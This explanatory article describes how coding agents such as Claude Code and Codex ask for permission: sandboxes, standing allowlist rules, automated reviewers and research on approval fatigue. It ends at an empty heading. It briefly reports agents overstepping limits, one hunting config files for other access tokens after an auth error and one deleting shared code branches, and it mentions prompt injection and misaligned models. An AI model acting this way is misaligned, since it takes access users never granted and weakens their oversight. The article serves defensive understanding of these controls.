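# Pre-approved routine actions for coding agents

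## How coding agents ask for permission

A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read and edit files, run commands and use other software tools. A programmer types a request in ordinary language, such as "find out why the login page is slow", and the agent works through it in steps. It looks at the code, changes something, runs the result and looks again. Two widely used examples are Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. Both can work on the programmer's own computer, in a terminal or a code editor. Without further limits, a command that the agent runs there can do almost anything the programmer could do by typing it.

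Coding agents can delete a folder as easily as they can list its contents, so they include a permission system that decides whether each action runs immediately, waits for a person's answer, or is blocked. Ordinarily, the agent asks one question about one action. Pre-approved routine actions, such as running a project's tests or formatting a file, run without a question because a person has already approved them.

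### From request to execution

A language model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot edit files or run commands by itself. The program around it sends it the user's request, the conversation so far and descriptions of the available tools. The model can reply with a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for one action, such as editing a file or running a shell command. For example, a tool call might name the shell as the tool and `npm test` as the command, which runs the tests in many JavaScript projects. The program checks the call against the permission settings before deciding whether to run it. It then sends the test output, error or refusal back to the model as text, and the model produces another tool call or a final answer. A single user request can set off dozens of these rounds.

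The check has three possible results. *Allow* means the action runs immediately. *Deny* means it does not run; the model receives the refusal and can try another route. *Ask* means the program pauses until the user answers a permission prompt showing the command or edit. The prompt often offers more options than yes or no. In Codex, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, users can approve the action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session.

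Two kinds of setting determine whether a coding agent asks for permission. Rules attach allow, ask or deny to a pattern of actions. A general setting for the whole session, which Claude Code calls the permission mode, covers whatever the rules leave open. Anthropic's documentation describes a Manual mode that stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, but lets the agent read project files and run read-only commands without approval. Deny rules hold in every mode, even the one that switches prompts off. Claude Code also does not automatically approve a few actions in any mode, including commands that would wipe the whole disk or the user's home folder, although a user who has switched prompts off can switch off that last prompt as well.

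Programmers also run agents when nobody is there to answer a permission request, for instance on a server that tests each new version of a program overnight. In Manual mode, Claude Code's non-interactive command, `claude -p`, refuses any call that would need approval unless the person who set up the run has provided for it, with an allow rule or some other means of answering. A missing rule delays a person at the keyboard by a few seconds, but it can make an unattended run fail its whole task.

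### What the sandbox adds

A prompt shows the command as written, which can reveal very little about what will run. The effect of `npm test`, for example, depends on the test files, the project's configuration and any other programs that these start. A person who approves the command approves all of this without seeing most of it.

A sandbox is a set of limits, enforced by the operating system, on what the agent's commands can read, write or reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the sandbox defines the technical boundaries, while the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask before crossing them. The limits also apply to everything a command starts, including version-control tools, package managers and test runners. If a test script tries to overwrite a file outside the permitted directories, the operating system blocks the write, even if the command looked harmless to the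 user.

Codex has three built-in settings for limiting local commands. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, one lets commands only read, one lets them write inside the project and the system's temporary folders, and one removes the local limits. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that the second setting, `workspace-write`, keeps network access off unless the user turns it on. It also keeps some folders inside the project read-only, including `.git`, where the version-control program Git stores the project's history, and `.codex`, which is for Codex's own files.

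The sandbox and the approval policy are independent. A user can combine a read-only sandbox with a policy of never asking, which prevents the agent from making any changes. Without a sandbox, the same policy lets the agent change anything without asking. With the middle sandbox setting and a policy of asking at the boundary, the agent does most work without asking and prompts the user only when it needs something the sandbox blocks. Claude Code also separates the two controls. Its mode determines whether it asks before an action, and its sandbox determines what the action can reach once it runs.

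Sandboxes also have drawbacks. Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. A sandbox also applies the same limits whether or not the user wanted the action, so an agent can delete a day's unsaved work inside the project folder without exceeding them. A permission prompt could let the user stop the deletion, provided they read it.

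### A failing test, prompt by prompt

Suppose a user of a small JavaScript project types "the date test fails, please fix it". The table shows one plausible sequence of actions that could follow. Claude Code in Manual mode asks before almost every edit and command, but not before reading. The table assumes that the user approves each action once and never tells Claude Code to remember an answer. The last column shows the same work in Codex with the `workspace-write` sandbox, set to ask when an action would cross the sandbox's boundary.

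| Tool call | Claude Code, Manual mode | Codex, asking at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Read the test and the date function | runs | runs |
| Run the tests; a package is missing | stop 1 | runs |
| Install the package, which the project already lists | stop 2 | stop 1 (network) |
| Run the tests; the date test fails | stop 3 | runs |
| Edit the date function | stop 4 | runs |
| Run the tests; a different test now fails | stop 5 | runs |
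| Edit the function again | stop 6 | runs |
| Run the tests; all pass | stop 7 | runs |
| Display the changes | runs | runs |
| Record the changes in Git | stop 8 | stop 2 (writes to `.git`) |

The agent asks eight questions for a repair of perhaps two lines, and four of them are the same question about the same command. The actions also carry quite different risks. Installing a package brings in code from outside the project and may run some of it immediately, while the edits are easy to review and undo. Claude Code's intermediate `acceptEdits` mode allows edits in the working folder without asking, which would remove stops 4 and 6. In its auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place, so the user would probably see no prompts.

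Each permission request holds up the work until somebody answers, which may take a while if the user is away. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes this as a large loss of productivity and gives the example of agents that stop every few minutes to ask permission to fetch a web page. Anthropic's engineers also describe approval fatigue, in which users become less attentive as the prompts accumulate.

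### Why an agent's action may do harm

Coding agents ask for permission because some tool calls do damage. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and only one of them requires anything like bad intent from the model.

The first is overeagerness, in which the agent is working on what the user asked for but takes a step the user would not have approved. In one case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens that might work. Anthropic says this behaviour is hard to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving, taken further than the user authorised.

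An honest mistake is different because the agent has a fact wrong, usually about how far an action's effects reach. Anthropic's example is an agent that mistakes a shared resource for a test resource. If an agent empties a shared database because it believes the database is only for testing, it has carried out its instructions on the wrong database.

Another possibility is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, file or tool output that the agent reads while working, diverting it from the user's task to the attacker's. The remaining possibility is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in the same article that it did not see this in practice at the time, though it evaluates every model it releases for it. Anthropic was reporting on its own models, and the article gives no further evidence for the claim.

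In practice, overeagerness is hard to distinguish from an honest mistake. Anthropic's log includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of the code) from a shared server. The company classifies this as overeagerness, but it could equally be called a mistake.

The label may not matter much for the permission check. Anthropic points out that the defence in all four cases is to block the action, and a program can do that without identifying the cause. The cause does affect which control is likely to help. With an honest mistake, the user often has the missing fact, here that colleagues use that database, and a prompt lets them supply it. With planted instructions, the user may have no reason to suspect a web page that the agent read ten minutes earlier, so a sandbox without network access probably helps more than a prompt. The search for tokens fits neither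 case neatly. Vaughan (2026) writes in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, an independent blog post, that the `workspace-write` sandbox lets commands read anywhere on the machine. If that is right, the search itself would go through without a prompt, and Codex would stop only when the agent tried to use a token over the network.

### The current default settings

Most people never change a default, so a product's initial settings matter a great deal. Claude Code used to start in Manual mode. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that from 14 August new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode. An update of 22 October extended the change to most other Claude apps on those plans, with the rollout to begin the following week. According to Anthropic's newest documentation, interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and in the VS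 Code editor start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. Manual mode remains the default for `claude -p` and for programs built on Anthropic's agent toolkit (from version 2.1.302), and for organisations that use the configuration for HIPAA, the American law on health data. A user or an administrator can set a different default.

Codex still asks the user for permission. OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), an undated page in Chinese, recommends the "Ask for approval" mode for most tasks. In this mode, the agent works in the `workspace-write` sandbox and asks the user when it needs to go beyond it. In the ChatGPT desktop app, which also runs local tasks of this kind, the two looser modes appear in the menu only after the user enables them in the settings. One sends the requests to an automated reviewer, and the other gives the agent full access. Older instructions for Codex also mention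 a stricter policy, `untrusted`, under which Codex asked before running any command outside a trusted set. Vaughan reports that OpenAI removed this policy in version 0.149.0.

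## What a standing permission is

In the failing-test example, the user answered the same question about `npm test` four times. Claude Code's prompt for that command lets the user answer it once by choosing "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *" instead of "Yes". This grants a standing permission, a decision made in advance that every action of a stated kind may run without a prompt. The standing permissions in force make up the agent's allowlist, also called a whitelist.

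The asterisk stands for any text that might follow, so the user has looked at one command and approved every command that starts the same way. Anyone who grants a standing permission is approving actions the agent has not proposed yet, so the terms matter more than they do for a one-time approval.

### The terms of the grant

In Claude Code, a user can grant a standing permission from a prompt or by writing a rule. A team can keep rules in a settings file inside the project, so that everyone who copies the project gets them. An administrator can set rules for a whole organisation that users cannot override. Codex has similar organisation-wide rules, which OpenAI uses to keep its own staff's copies of Codex inside the sandbox.

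The team's settings file creates a problem, because a stranger can publish a project whose settings allow everything. Anthropic therefore does not apply a project's allow rules until the user accepts a dialog that lists them. The project's ask and deny rules apply without that step, since they can only restrict the agent.

The grant also has to identify the actions it covers, usually by a text pattern. Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the option would allow. If the user chooses it for several commands joined on one line, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval. For example, choosing it for `git status && npm test` saves a rule only for `npm test`, because `git status` only reads and doesn't need approval. Codex rules can also include a written justification, so someone who inherits the list later can see what a rule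 was for. OpenAI's published example allows two commands that view and list proposed code changes on GitHub, with the justification that they are read-only.

Where a standing permission applies and how long it lasts vary more than a user might guess from the prompt. Claude Code normally stores a saved command approval at the root of the repository, the folder whose history Git tracks. The approval applies to every later session in that repository, but not in others. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, a "don't ask again" answer is permanent for a shell command but lasts only until the session ends for file edits. If a user gives that answer for both a test command and file edits on Monday, Claude Code will ask about edits again in a new session on Tuesday, but not about the test command.

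Other rules can override a standing permission. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. The first matching rule applies, even if a later one is narrower. For example, if one rule denies every command of Amazon's `aws` tool and another allows only the command that lists stored files, Claude Code still blocks the listing. For most settings, a project's value replaces the user's own, but permission rules from all levels are combined, so a deny rule at any level overrides an allow rule at any other. An administrator can also make the organisation's rules the only ones that apply, which disables every standing permission that users have granted themselves.

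A user can withdraw a permission by running `/permissions`, which lists each rule and the file it came from, and removing the rule. In current versions, the change takes effect from the agent's next tool call, even in the middle of a task. It does not undo actions that have already run.

### Other ways to stop asking

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys 59 academic papers, 21 production systems and 26 security plugins up to April 2026. Of the 21 production systems, 16 let people set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 ask for approval while the agent runs, and 14 let people write policies beforehand. Standing permissions fall into both of the last two groups, since a user can create one by answering a prompt or by editing a file. The most common kind of prompt in the production systems was an allow-or-deny prompt that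 can remember the answer.

These counts give a reasonable but rough picture of the field. They rest on public documentation, and one researcher classified four fifths of the material, with spot-checks by a second. They also come from a position paper written to argue that people must stay involved in security decisions.

| Decision | What it covers | Who decides, and when | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
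| One-time approval | one tool call | the user, at the prompt | after that call |
| Session approval | a kind of action | the user, usually at the first prompt | with the session |
| Standing permission | a kind of action | a user, team or administrator, in advance | when somebody removes it |
| Plan approval | the proposed steps of one job | the user, before the work starts | with the job |
| Automated review | calls that no rule has settled | a second model, at each call | usually after that call |
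| All checks off | nearly everything | the user, usually at the start of a session | usually with the session |

A session approval is the closest thing to a standing permission. Both cover a kind of action, and the only real difference is that a session approval expires without anyone having to remember to revoke it.

Approving a plan cuts across the other categories, because a plan contains many kinds of action but only for one job. In ACE, a research system in the survey, a single decision on an abstract plan replaces the prompts for the individual steps. Devin, a coding agent from the company Cognition, asks once about the plan and again when the finished changes are ready for review. In Claude Code, approving a plan settles the direction of the work but not how the steps are checked. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the user who approves a plan also chooses whether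 to approve each edit by hand or let auto mode take over.

An automated reviewer, such as the one in Claude Code's auto mode, can take the conversation into account, but a rule cannot. A rule that allows `git push`, the command that sends changes to a shared server, applies whether the user has just typed "publish this" or "don't push yet". Claude Code's reviewer would treat the second message as a reason to block the push. However, it rereads that message at each check and may lose it when the program shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a guarantee that a command will be blocked.

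A standing permission can exempt an action from automated review as well as from the user's approval. In auto mode, Claude Code applies its rules first and generally sends the reviewer only the actions those rules don't decide, except for reads and ordinary edits in the project, which run without review. This is presumably why Anthropic suspends allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one for all shell commands, until the user leaves auto mode. A narrow rule for `npm test` stays in force.

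Wang and colleagues wrote in their survey that no deployed system trusts a language model alone to determine whether an action is safe. Auto mode has since become the starting mode for many Claude Code users, which makes the claim look dated. It still partly holds, because Claude Code applies its rules first and goes back to prompting after the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in total. But if the reviewer blocks nothing and no rule calls for a prompt, a person may never approve a command during the session. Wang and colleagues also found no production system that screened actions by risk and asked only about the dangerous ones, although they described Codex as coming close. The automated reviewer that OpenAI described in May 2026 comes closer, since it can approve low-risk requests to leave the sandbox without interrupting the user.

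A user who switches off all checks makes no judgment about which kinds of action to allow. Claude Code's setting for this is `bypassPermissions`, where allow rules have no effect because nearly everything already runs. Anthropic tells users to keep it for isolated environments such as containers, where the agent cannot damage the host machine. The opposite setting, `dontAsk`, refuses any call that would otherwise produce a prompt, so the agent can do little beyond reading files and taking the actions on the allowlist.

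Wang and colleagues' main complaint about remembered approvals is that they accumulate. Each "always allow" widens what the agent may do, and in their survey they count only two systems with any support for narrowing it again: the code editor Cursor (in its administrator policy) and the agent OpenClaw. That count is too harsh on Claude Code, where a user can delete a rule, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that editing the settings can narrow permissions. Their more careful claim there, that people rarely do this in practice, sounds right, but the survey includes no measurement of it. They also found no production system that shows users how far their approvals have expanded the agent's permissions during a session.

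### The standard change

IT departments were approving routine work in advance long before coding agents existed. ITIL, a widely used guide to running IT services, defines a standard change as a low-risk change that the organisation understands well, has documented and has authorised in advance. Installing monthly security updates on office computers could be one. Somebody assesses the procedure when the department first adopts it, and staff can then carry it out each month without asking for approval again. The organisation assesses and approves other changes individually, with a faster process for emergencies.

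The same reasoning applies well to coding agents. Asking someone to approve an action they will always approve adds little but delay. Under ITIL, someone should also have assessed the risk and written down the procedure before the authorisation takes effect. A programmer who clicks "don't ask again" halfway through a task may have done neither.

The comparison with a standard change fails because the approver is approving something different. A standard change is a fixed procedure with known steps in a known order, so anyone who assesses the procedure is assessing what will happen. A standing permission covers single actions, and the agent chooses which to take, in what order and with what content. Suppose a user allows edits inside the project and also allows `npm test`. The agent can rewrite a test file and then run it, so the test command may do something different each time. Each permission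 looks modest on its own, but together they let the agent run code it has just written.

A user can bring a standing permission closer to a standard change by permitting less. Anthropic gives a recipe for automated test runs that puts Claude Code in `dontAsk` mode and lists only `npm test` and file reading as tools. Built-in read-only commands still run, but the agent cannot edit the tests through its editing tools, so it runs them more or less as the programmers left them. This setup is little use for repairing the date function, because the agent could find the fault but would not have permission to fix it.

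### How many prompts a permission saves

In an invented log of 100 permission prompts from a week's work, 45 are for file edits, 30 for running tests or the code formatter, 15 for read-only commands, and 10 for anything else. A standing permission for edits leaves 55 prompts. Adding one for tests and formatting leaves 25, and adding another for read-only commands leaves 10.

Each permission saves one prompt for every action it covers, regardless of how safe the action is. Read-only commands are the safest of the three groups and save the fewest prompts. A harmless command that the agent uses once a month saves twelve prompts a year, while a permission to publish code to customers might save twelve in a day. Choosing permissions only by the number of prompts they save could easily produce a dangerous list.

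The number of prompts each new permission removes also drops quickly after the first few. Three permissions removed 90 prompts here. If the last ten prompts concern ten different kinds of action, removing them takes ten more permissions, and somebody has to think about each one to avoid a single prompt a week.

A real log would probably show a smaller drop. If the agent joined five of the test runs to an unlisted command, those five would still produce prompts, because Claude Code requires every part of a joined command to qualify. If the permission for edits lasted only for the session, and the week had eight sessions with edits, the first edit in each would also produce a prompt. Together, these would leave 23 prompts instead of 10.

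Few published measurements exist. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the October announcement of Claude Code's sandbox, reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 per cent in the company's internal usage. The announcement does not give the number of users or sessions, the period, or the settings used for comparison. Wang and colleagues repeat the figure but did not measure it themselves.

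The figure is also for sandboxing, which lets a command run without a prompt because the sandbox limits what it can reach, whereas an allowlist permits specific kinds of command. The 84 per cent therefore gives little idea of how many prompts a list of permitted actions would save. Anthropic describes the reduction as safe, but it published no count of harmful actions before and after. It also didn't break down the 16 per cent of prompts that remained, so they may have been the requests that most needed a person's attention, or just the ones that needed the network.

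## Does asking less often make people safer?

Standing permissions save time, and their defenders claim that fewer prompts also make people safer. Gomes and McPeak, writing for the company that makes the code editor Cursor, say that asking for permission too often "creates its own safety problem" because people stop reading carefully after enough prompts.

This sounds odd at first, since every prompt is a chance to catch a mistake. The argument for it has three premises:

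1. A person pays less attention to each prompt as the prompts multiply.
2. Most prompts concern harmless actions.
3. When the harmless prompts disappear, the person's attention returns to the ones that remain.

The first two only describe what is wrong with frequent prompts. The claim that fewer prompts would fix it rests on the third.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) turns the argument into a model. Turan compares a program that sends a person five actions a day for approval with one that sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the person is probably clicking without reading, even though most people would call the second program safer. Turan then simulates a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews. After that, each review lowers the chance of a catch by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20 per cent.

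Turan ran the simulation on 125 coding-agent actions, many chosen because they are hard to judge. With a limit of 25 reviews, the fewest dangerous actions got through when the program asked about 64 per cent of all actions. At that rate, 42 per cent of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 57 per cent when the program asked about everything.

Turan says that this follows from the assumed reviewer and is not a finding about real people. The simulated reviewer is fully attentive whenever there are few prompts, so the third premise is an assumption of the model.

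### Attention falls as prompts multiply

Habituation probably contributes to "approval fatigue", along with the tiredness the term suggests. Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps happening without consequences. Unlike tiredness, it can persist into a new session after the person has rested.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on security prompts from long before coding agents existed. Studies of permission requests on Android phones found that users paid limited attention to them and understood them poorly. Studies of browser warnings and similar security messages found that repeated exposure can reduce attention, but that a message's appearance also affects how people respond, so the number of prompts is not the only thing that matters.

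Anthropic tested the premise with a coding agent and published the result in August 2026, in the article that announced auto mode as the default. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

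Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the dangerous command, while auto mode's reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

The premise predicts that drop, but the refusal rate was already very low at the start. If all the testers had kept to the early rate, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143. The decline therefore accounts for roughly 36 of the 910 approvals, or 4 per cent. The testers may have given the other approvals because they had brought the habit of clicking "yes" from other software, did not understand the command, or did not care.

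There are good reasons to be cautious about the figures. Anthropic sells Claude Code and ran the study to help justify a product decision, which a low human score supports. The article summarises the data without giving them in full, and it doesn't say how the study determined when the dangerous prompt would appear. If it appeared after a fixed time, the testers who approved fastest would have seen the most prompts by then, so the 5 per cent might partly reflect haste rather than fatigue. The article also doesn't say how many testers had seen 50 prompts. The testers' occupation is unclear too, because the text calls them professional testers, but a chart caption reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog calls them "paid developers".

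The testers also worked in a throwaway environment, so they would lose nothing of their own by approving the deletion of a folder. Developers are probably more careful with their own work, so 13.6 per cent may well be too low for them.

Other features of the study should have the opposite effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more alert, and each met a dangerous command within a single session, whereas such commands are presumably much rarer in ordinary work. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that habituation becomes the main risk when violations are rare. Its own experiment used equal numbers of harmless and malicious requests, and it calls for studies that vary the proportion.

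Some evidence comes from real projects. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and had a model grade the harm in each. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the level of deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. People evidently let damaging actions through even when they have something at stake. How often this happens in ordinary sessions is unknown, because the analysis covered only flagged ones. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

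*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for approval. Over 11,429 reviews, as reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 per cent fewer comments on individual lines. The agents' pull requests had not become smaller. In the same projects over the same period, the approval rate for pull requests written by people fell.

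This looks like habituation to agents' work in particular. But reviewers may also have learned which agents they could trust, and developers may have learned to give agents better instructions. Reviewing a pull request is slower and more deliberate than answering a prompt in the middle of a job.

Willison wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection, but he readily believed that people tire of confirming things. That seems right, since the direction of the effect is well supported, though its size for developers at work is not known.

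### Most prompts concern harmless actions

Users of Claude Code approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic put the approval rate at 93 per cent in March 2026 and 97 per cent in August. The company says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but also that such a high rate suggests many users approve by reflex. Both may be true, but nobody can tell from the approval rate alone.

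Suppose that users refuse only actions that deserve it. The share of prompts they refuse is then the share that deserves refusal multiplied by the share of those that they catch. Very different situations give the same 97 per cent:

| Prompts in 1,000 that deserve refusal | Share the user catches | Refusals | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 30 | 97% |
| 60 | 50% | 30 | 97% |
| 220 | 13.6% | 30 | 97% |

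The top row describes a perfectly careful user with a fairly safe agent. The bottom row uses the catch rate from Anthropic's experiment, which would mean that more than a fifth of all prompts were for actions that should not run. That seems implausibly high for an agent that mostly edits files and runs tests. More likely, people also refuse harmless commands, for example because they want the agent to try something else. In that case, even the 3 per cent refusal rate is a poor measure of danger.

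The rise from 93 to 97 per cent is also hard to interpret. Users may have become more careless, but the agents may have improved in those five months. Auto mode became available during that time too, so the people who still answered prompts in August may have differed from those who did in March.

The approval rate alone can't distinguish between the two explanations. One option is to plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether the user catches them, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes. Anthropic's experiment did this with its dangerous command, which measured how attentive people were but not how many ordinary prompts are harmless.

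Asking less often can make people safer only if someone other than the user judges the requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval, and OpenAI's automated reviewer refused only 7 of them, about 1 per cent.

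OpenAI calls the snapshot illustrative and warns that the proportions depend on the environment and the sandbox settings. The reviewer must also have made mistakes, but even if it missed four harmful requests for each one it caught, 95 per cent of the prompts would have been harmless. These prompts were requests to leave the sandbox, which are probably riskier than average. Claude Code's share of harmless prompts is probably higher in Manual mode, because it also asks about edits and test runs, which made up most of the eight prompts in the failing-test example. This premise seems the best supported of the three.

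Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual actions. Anthropic takes this as evidence that people scrutinise plans more closely. It does show that users will push back against the agent on some questions. A plan is about what the user wants to achieve, and it usually comes before the work starts, not in the middle of it.

Still, people have more reasons to reject a plan than a command such as `npm test`, which leaves little to disagree about. There may be several sensible ways to speed up a login page, and the user may prefer a different one from the agent's. The gap between 39 and 3 per cent therefore reflects how often people disagree with the agent as well as how carefully they read.

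### Does the attention come back?

To test the third premise, an experiment would have to show one group fewer harmless prompts than another and then show both groups the same harmful prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closest, but it compared whole permission systems rather than isolating the number of prompts.

Yan recruited people in the United States who did not work in the software industry, and analysed results from 113 of them. Each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of handling email, getting to the airport and arranging a trip. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, such as booking the airport ride. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading the user's private messages and buying a $25 airport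 lounge pass.

One group approved or refused every action. For another group, a model had already allowed eight harmless actions, and participants decided on the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach. Before the day began, the last group set standing rules for four categories of action (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information). For each category, participants chose whether the assistant could act automatically, had to ask first, or could never act. Five harmless actions, such as searching the inbox for trip confirmations, fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

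| | Approved every action | Automated review | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Prompts about overreach, per person | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Approved when asked about overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreach blocked in total | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The rules removed about two fifths of the prompts, but the people who wrote them blocked less overreach than those who answered every prompt. Yan puts the difference at 20.1 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) after adjusting for the actions and their order. The rules also did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

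Of the 140 rules that participants wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Most rules therefore left the decision until the action came up. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked only overreach, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". When the assistant asked, participants usually said yes. In this group, 148 overreach actions went ahead. Participants had personally approved 133 of them, and "allow" rules permitted the other 15.

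Comparing 66.8 per cent with 40.3 per cent is slightly unfair to the rule-writers, because anyone who had chosen "never" for a category received no prompts about it, and these were probably the people most likely to refuse. The total avoids this problem by counting all seven overreach actions for every participant. By that measure, the rule-writers still let 60 per cent through, compared with 40 per cent.

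The automated-review group is a better test of the premise. These participants saw eight fewer harmless prompts but all the same overreaching ones, which is what an ideal allowlist would achieve. If seeing fewer prompts had made them more attentive to the rest, they should have refused more of the overreach. They approved 46.1 per cent of it, compared with 40.3 per cent in the group that saw everything. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign of improvement.

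They did spend longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds on average compared with 8. This may only be because the prompts they no longer saw were ones they would have answered quickly.

One important limit of the experiment is that it included only eighteen actions. In Anthropic's study, the catch rate of 5 per cent came after 50 or more prompts, so Yan's participants may never have become fatigued. If they had not, asking less often could not have restored their attention. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the third premise, but it does not support the premise either.

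Overreach can also be harmless. In the group that approved everything, 88 per cent let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and many people would be glad of the call. Some of the approvals were surely considered decisions, but others are harder to explain that way. Before the simulated day, participants had said what they would want the assistant to do in similar situations. The rule-writers received 56 prompts about overreach that concerned something the participant had said the assistant should never do on its own, and they approved 24 of them.

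The tasks were everyday ones, the participants were not developers, and no real money or data was at risk. Programmers may judge a familiar command better than ordinary users judge an offer of travel insurance, or they may judge it worse because they are so used to such commands.

Yan also first assigned people to the three groups at random, but later recruited more participants only for the group that wrote rules, so the groups may not have been comparable. Yan therefore repeated the analysis with the original 94 participants, of whom only 16 had written rules. The difference between writing rules and approving every action was then 25.0 points, with an interval from 9.8 to 40.2, so the late recruits did not produce the result.

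It is unclear why the rule-writers approved so much. They may have felt that telling the assistant to "ask me first" had already dealt with the risk. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, including those in the group that blocked the least. But the groups differed in several ways, and the experiment cannot show which differences mattered.

Other research also does not support the premise that fewer interruptions leave people with more attention for the important ones. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, of whom 64 per cent said they often approve at least one kind of action without close review. Developers who gave their agents more freedom reported checking the remaining requests less closely, whereas the premise might lead us to expect closer checking. This is only a correlation, and developers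 who trust an agent may well both give it more freedom and check its requests less.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface for checking an agent's work. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but the interface had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

Adding information to prompts may improve safety more than showing fewer of them. In the experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, unsafe approvals fell mainly because reviewers received evidence about what the agent had done before the request. Even an attentive reviewer has little basis for a decision if they see only the last command.

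### When users switch the prompts off

Asking less often could also make people safer even if they pay no more attention to the prompts that remain. People who are fed up with prompts can turn them off, so a permission system that asks about everything may leave many users with no checks at all. With fewer prompts, more users might leave the checks on.

Many users avoid prompts. According to Anthropic, 25 per cent of interactive Claude Code sessions start in `bypassPermissions` mode, which switches nearly all checks off. It also reports that 62 per cent of users have used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. The second figure combines two very different decisions, since "don't ask again" may cover only `npm test`.

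Rules that people write by hand are often much too broad. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the terminal version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. Anthropic says that 5 per cent allow any shell command, and another 43 per cent allow any command that starts with a language interpreter such as `python`. An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so in practice the second kind of rule is nearly as broad as the first. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. Even if they are percentages of those with a rule, about a quarter of all users have given the agent permission to run almost anything.

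Trębacz and colleagues found the same thing at OpenAI, where a sizeable minority of internal users had allowed every command beginning with `python`. One person's settings always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its checks off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that 80 involved automatically approved actions, for example because the user had switched to a mode that never asks. It argues that users accept this risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. The reports cannot show whether such modes are more dangerous than others, since nobody knows how many sessions ended without an incident. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) warns that commercial agents rely so much on asking the user that people are likely to ignore warnings or grant too much access.

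Switching the prompts off can be reasonable. A developer may do it inside a container, as Anthropic recommends, or may prefer to watch the agent and step in when it goes wrong. An earlier Anthropic study partly supports this. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20 per cent of the time, while users with around 750 sessions did so more than 40 per cent of the time. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for the newer users. Interrupting works well when an agent is slowly rewriting the wrong file, but is less useful when a command deletes a database in half a second.

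Excessive prompts seem quite likely to drive some people to switch them off. The figures show that many users avoid prompts, but not how many would have kept them on if the agent had asked less often. Some would probably have switched them off anyway, because even an occasional prompt stops an agent that is supposed to work overnight.

### Which premises stand

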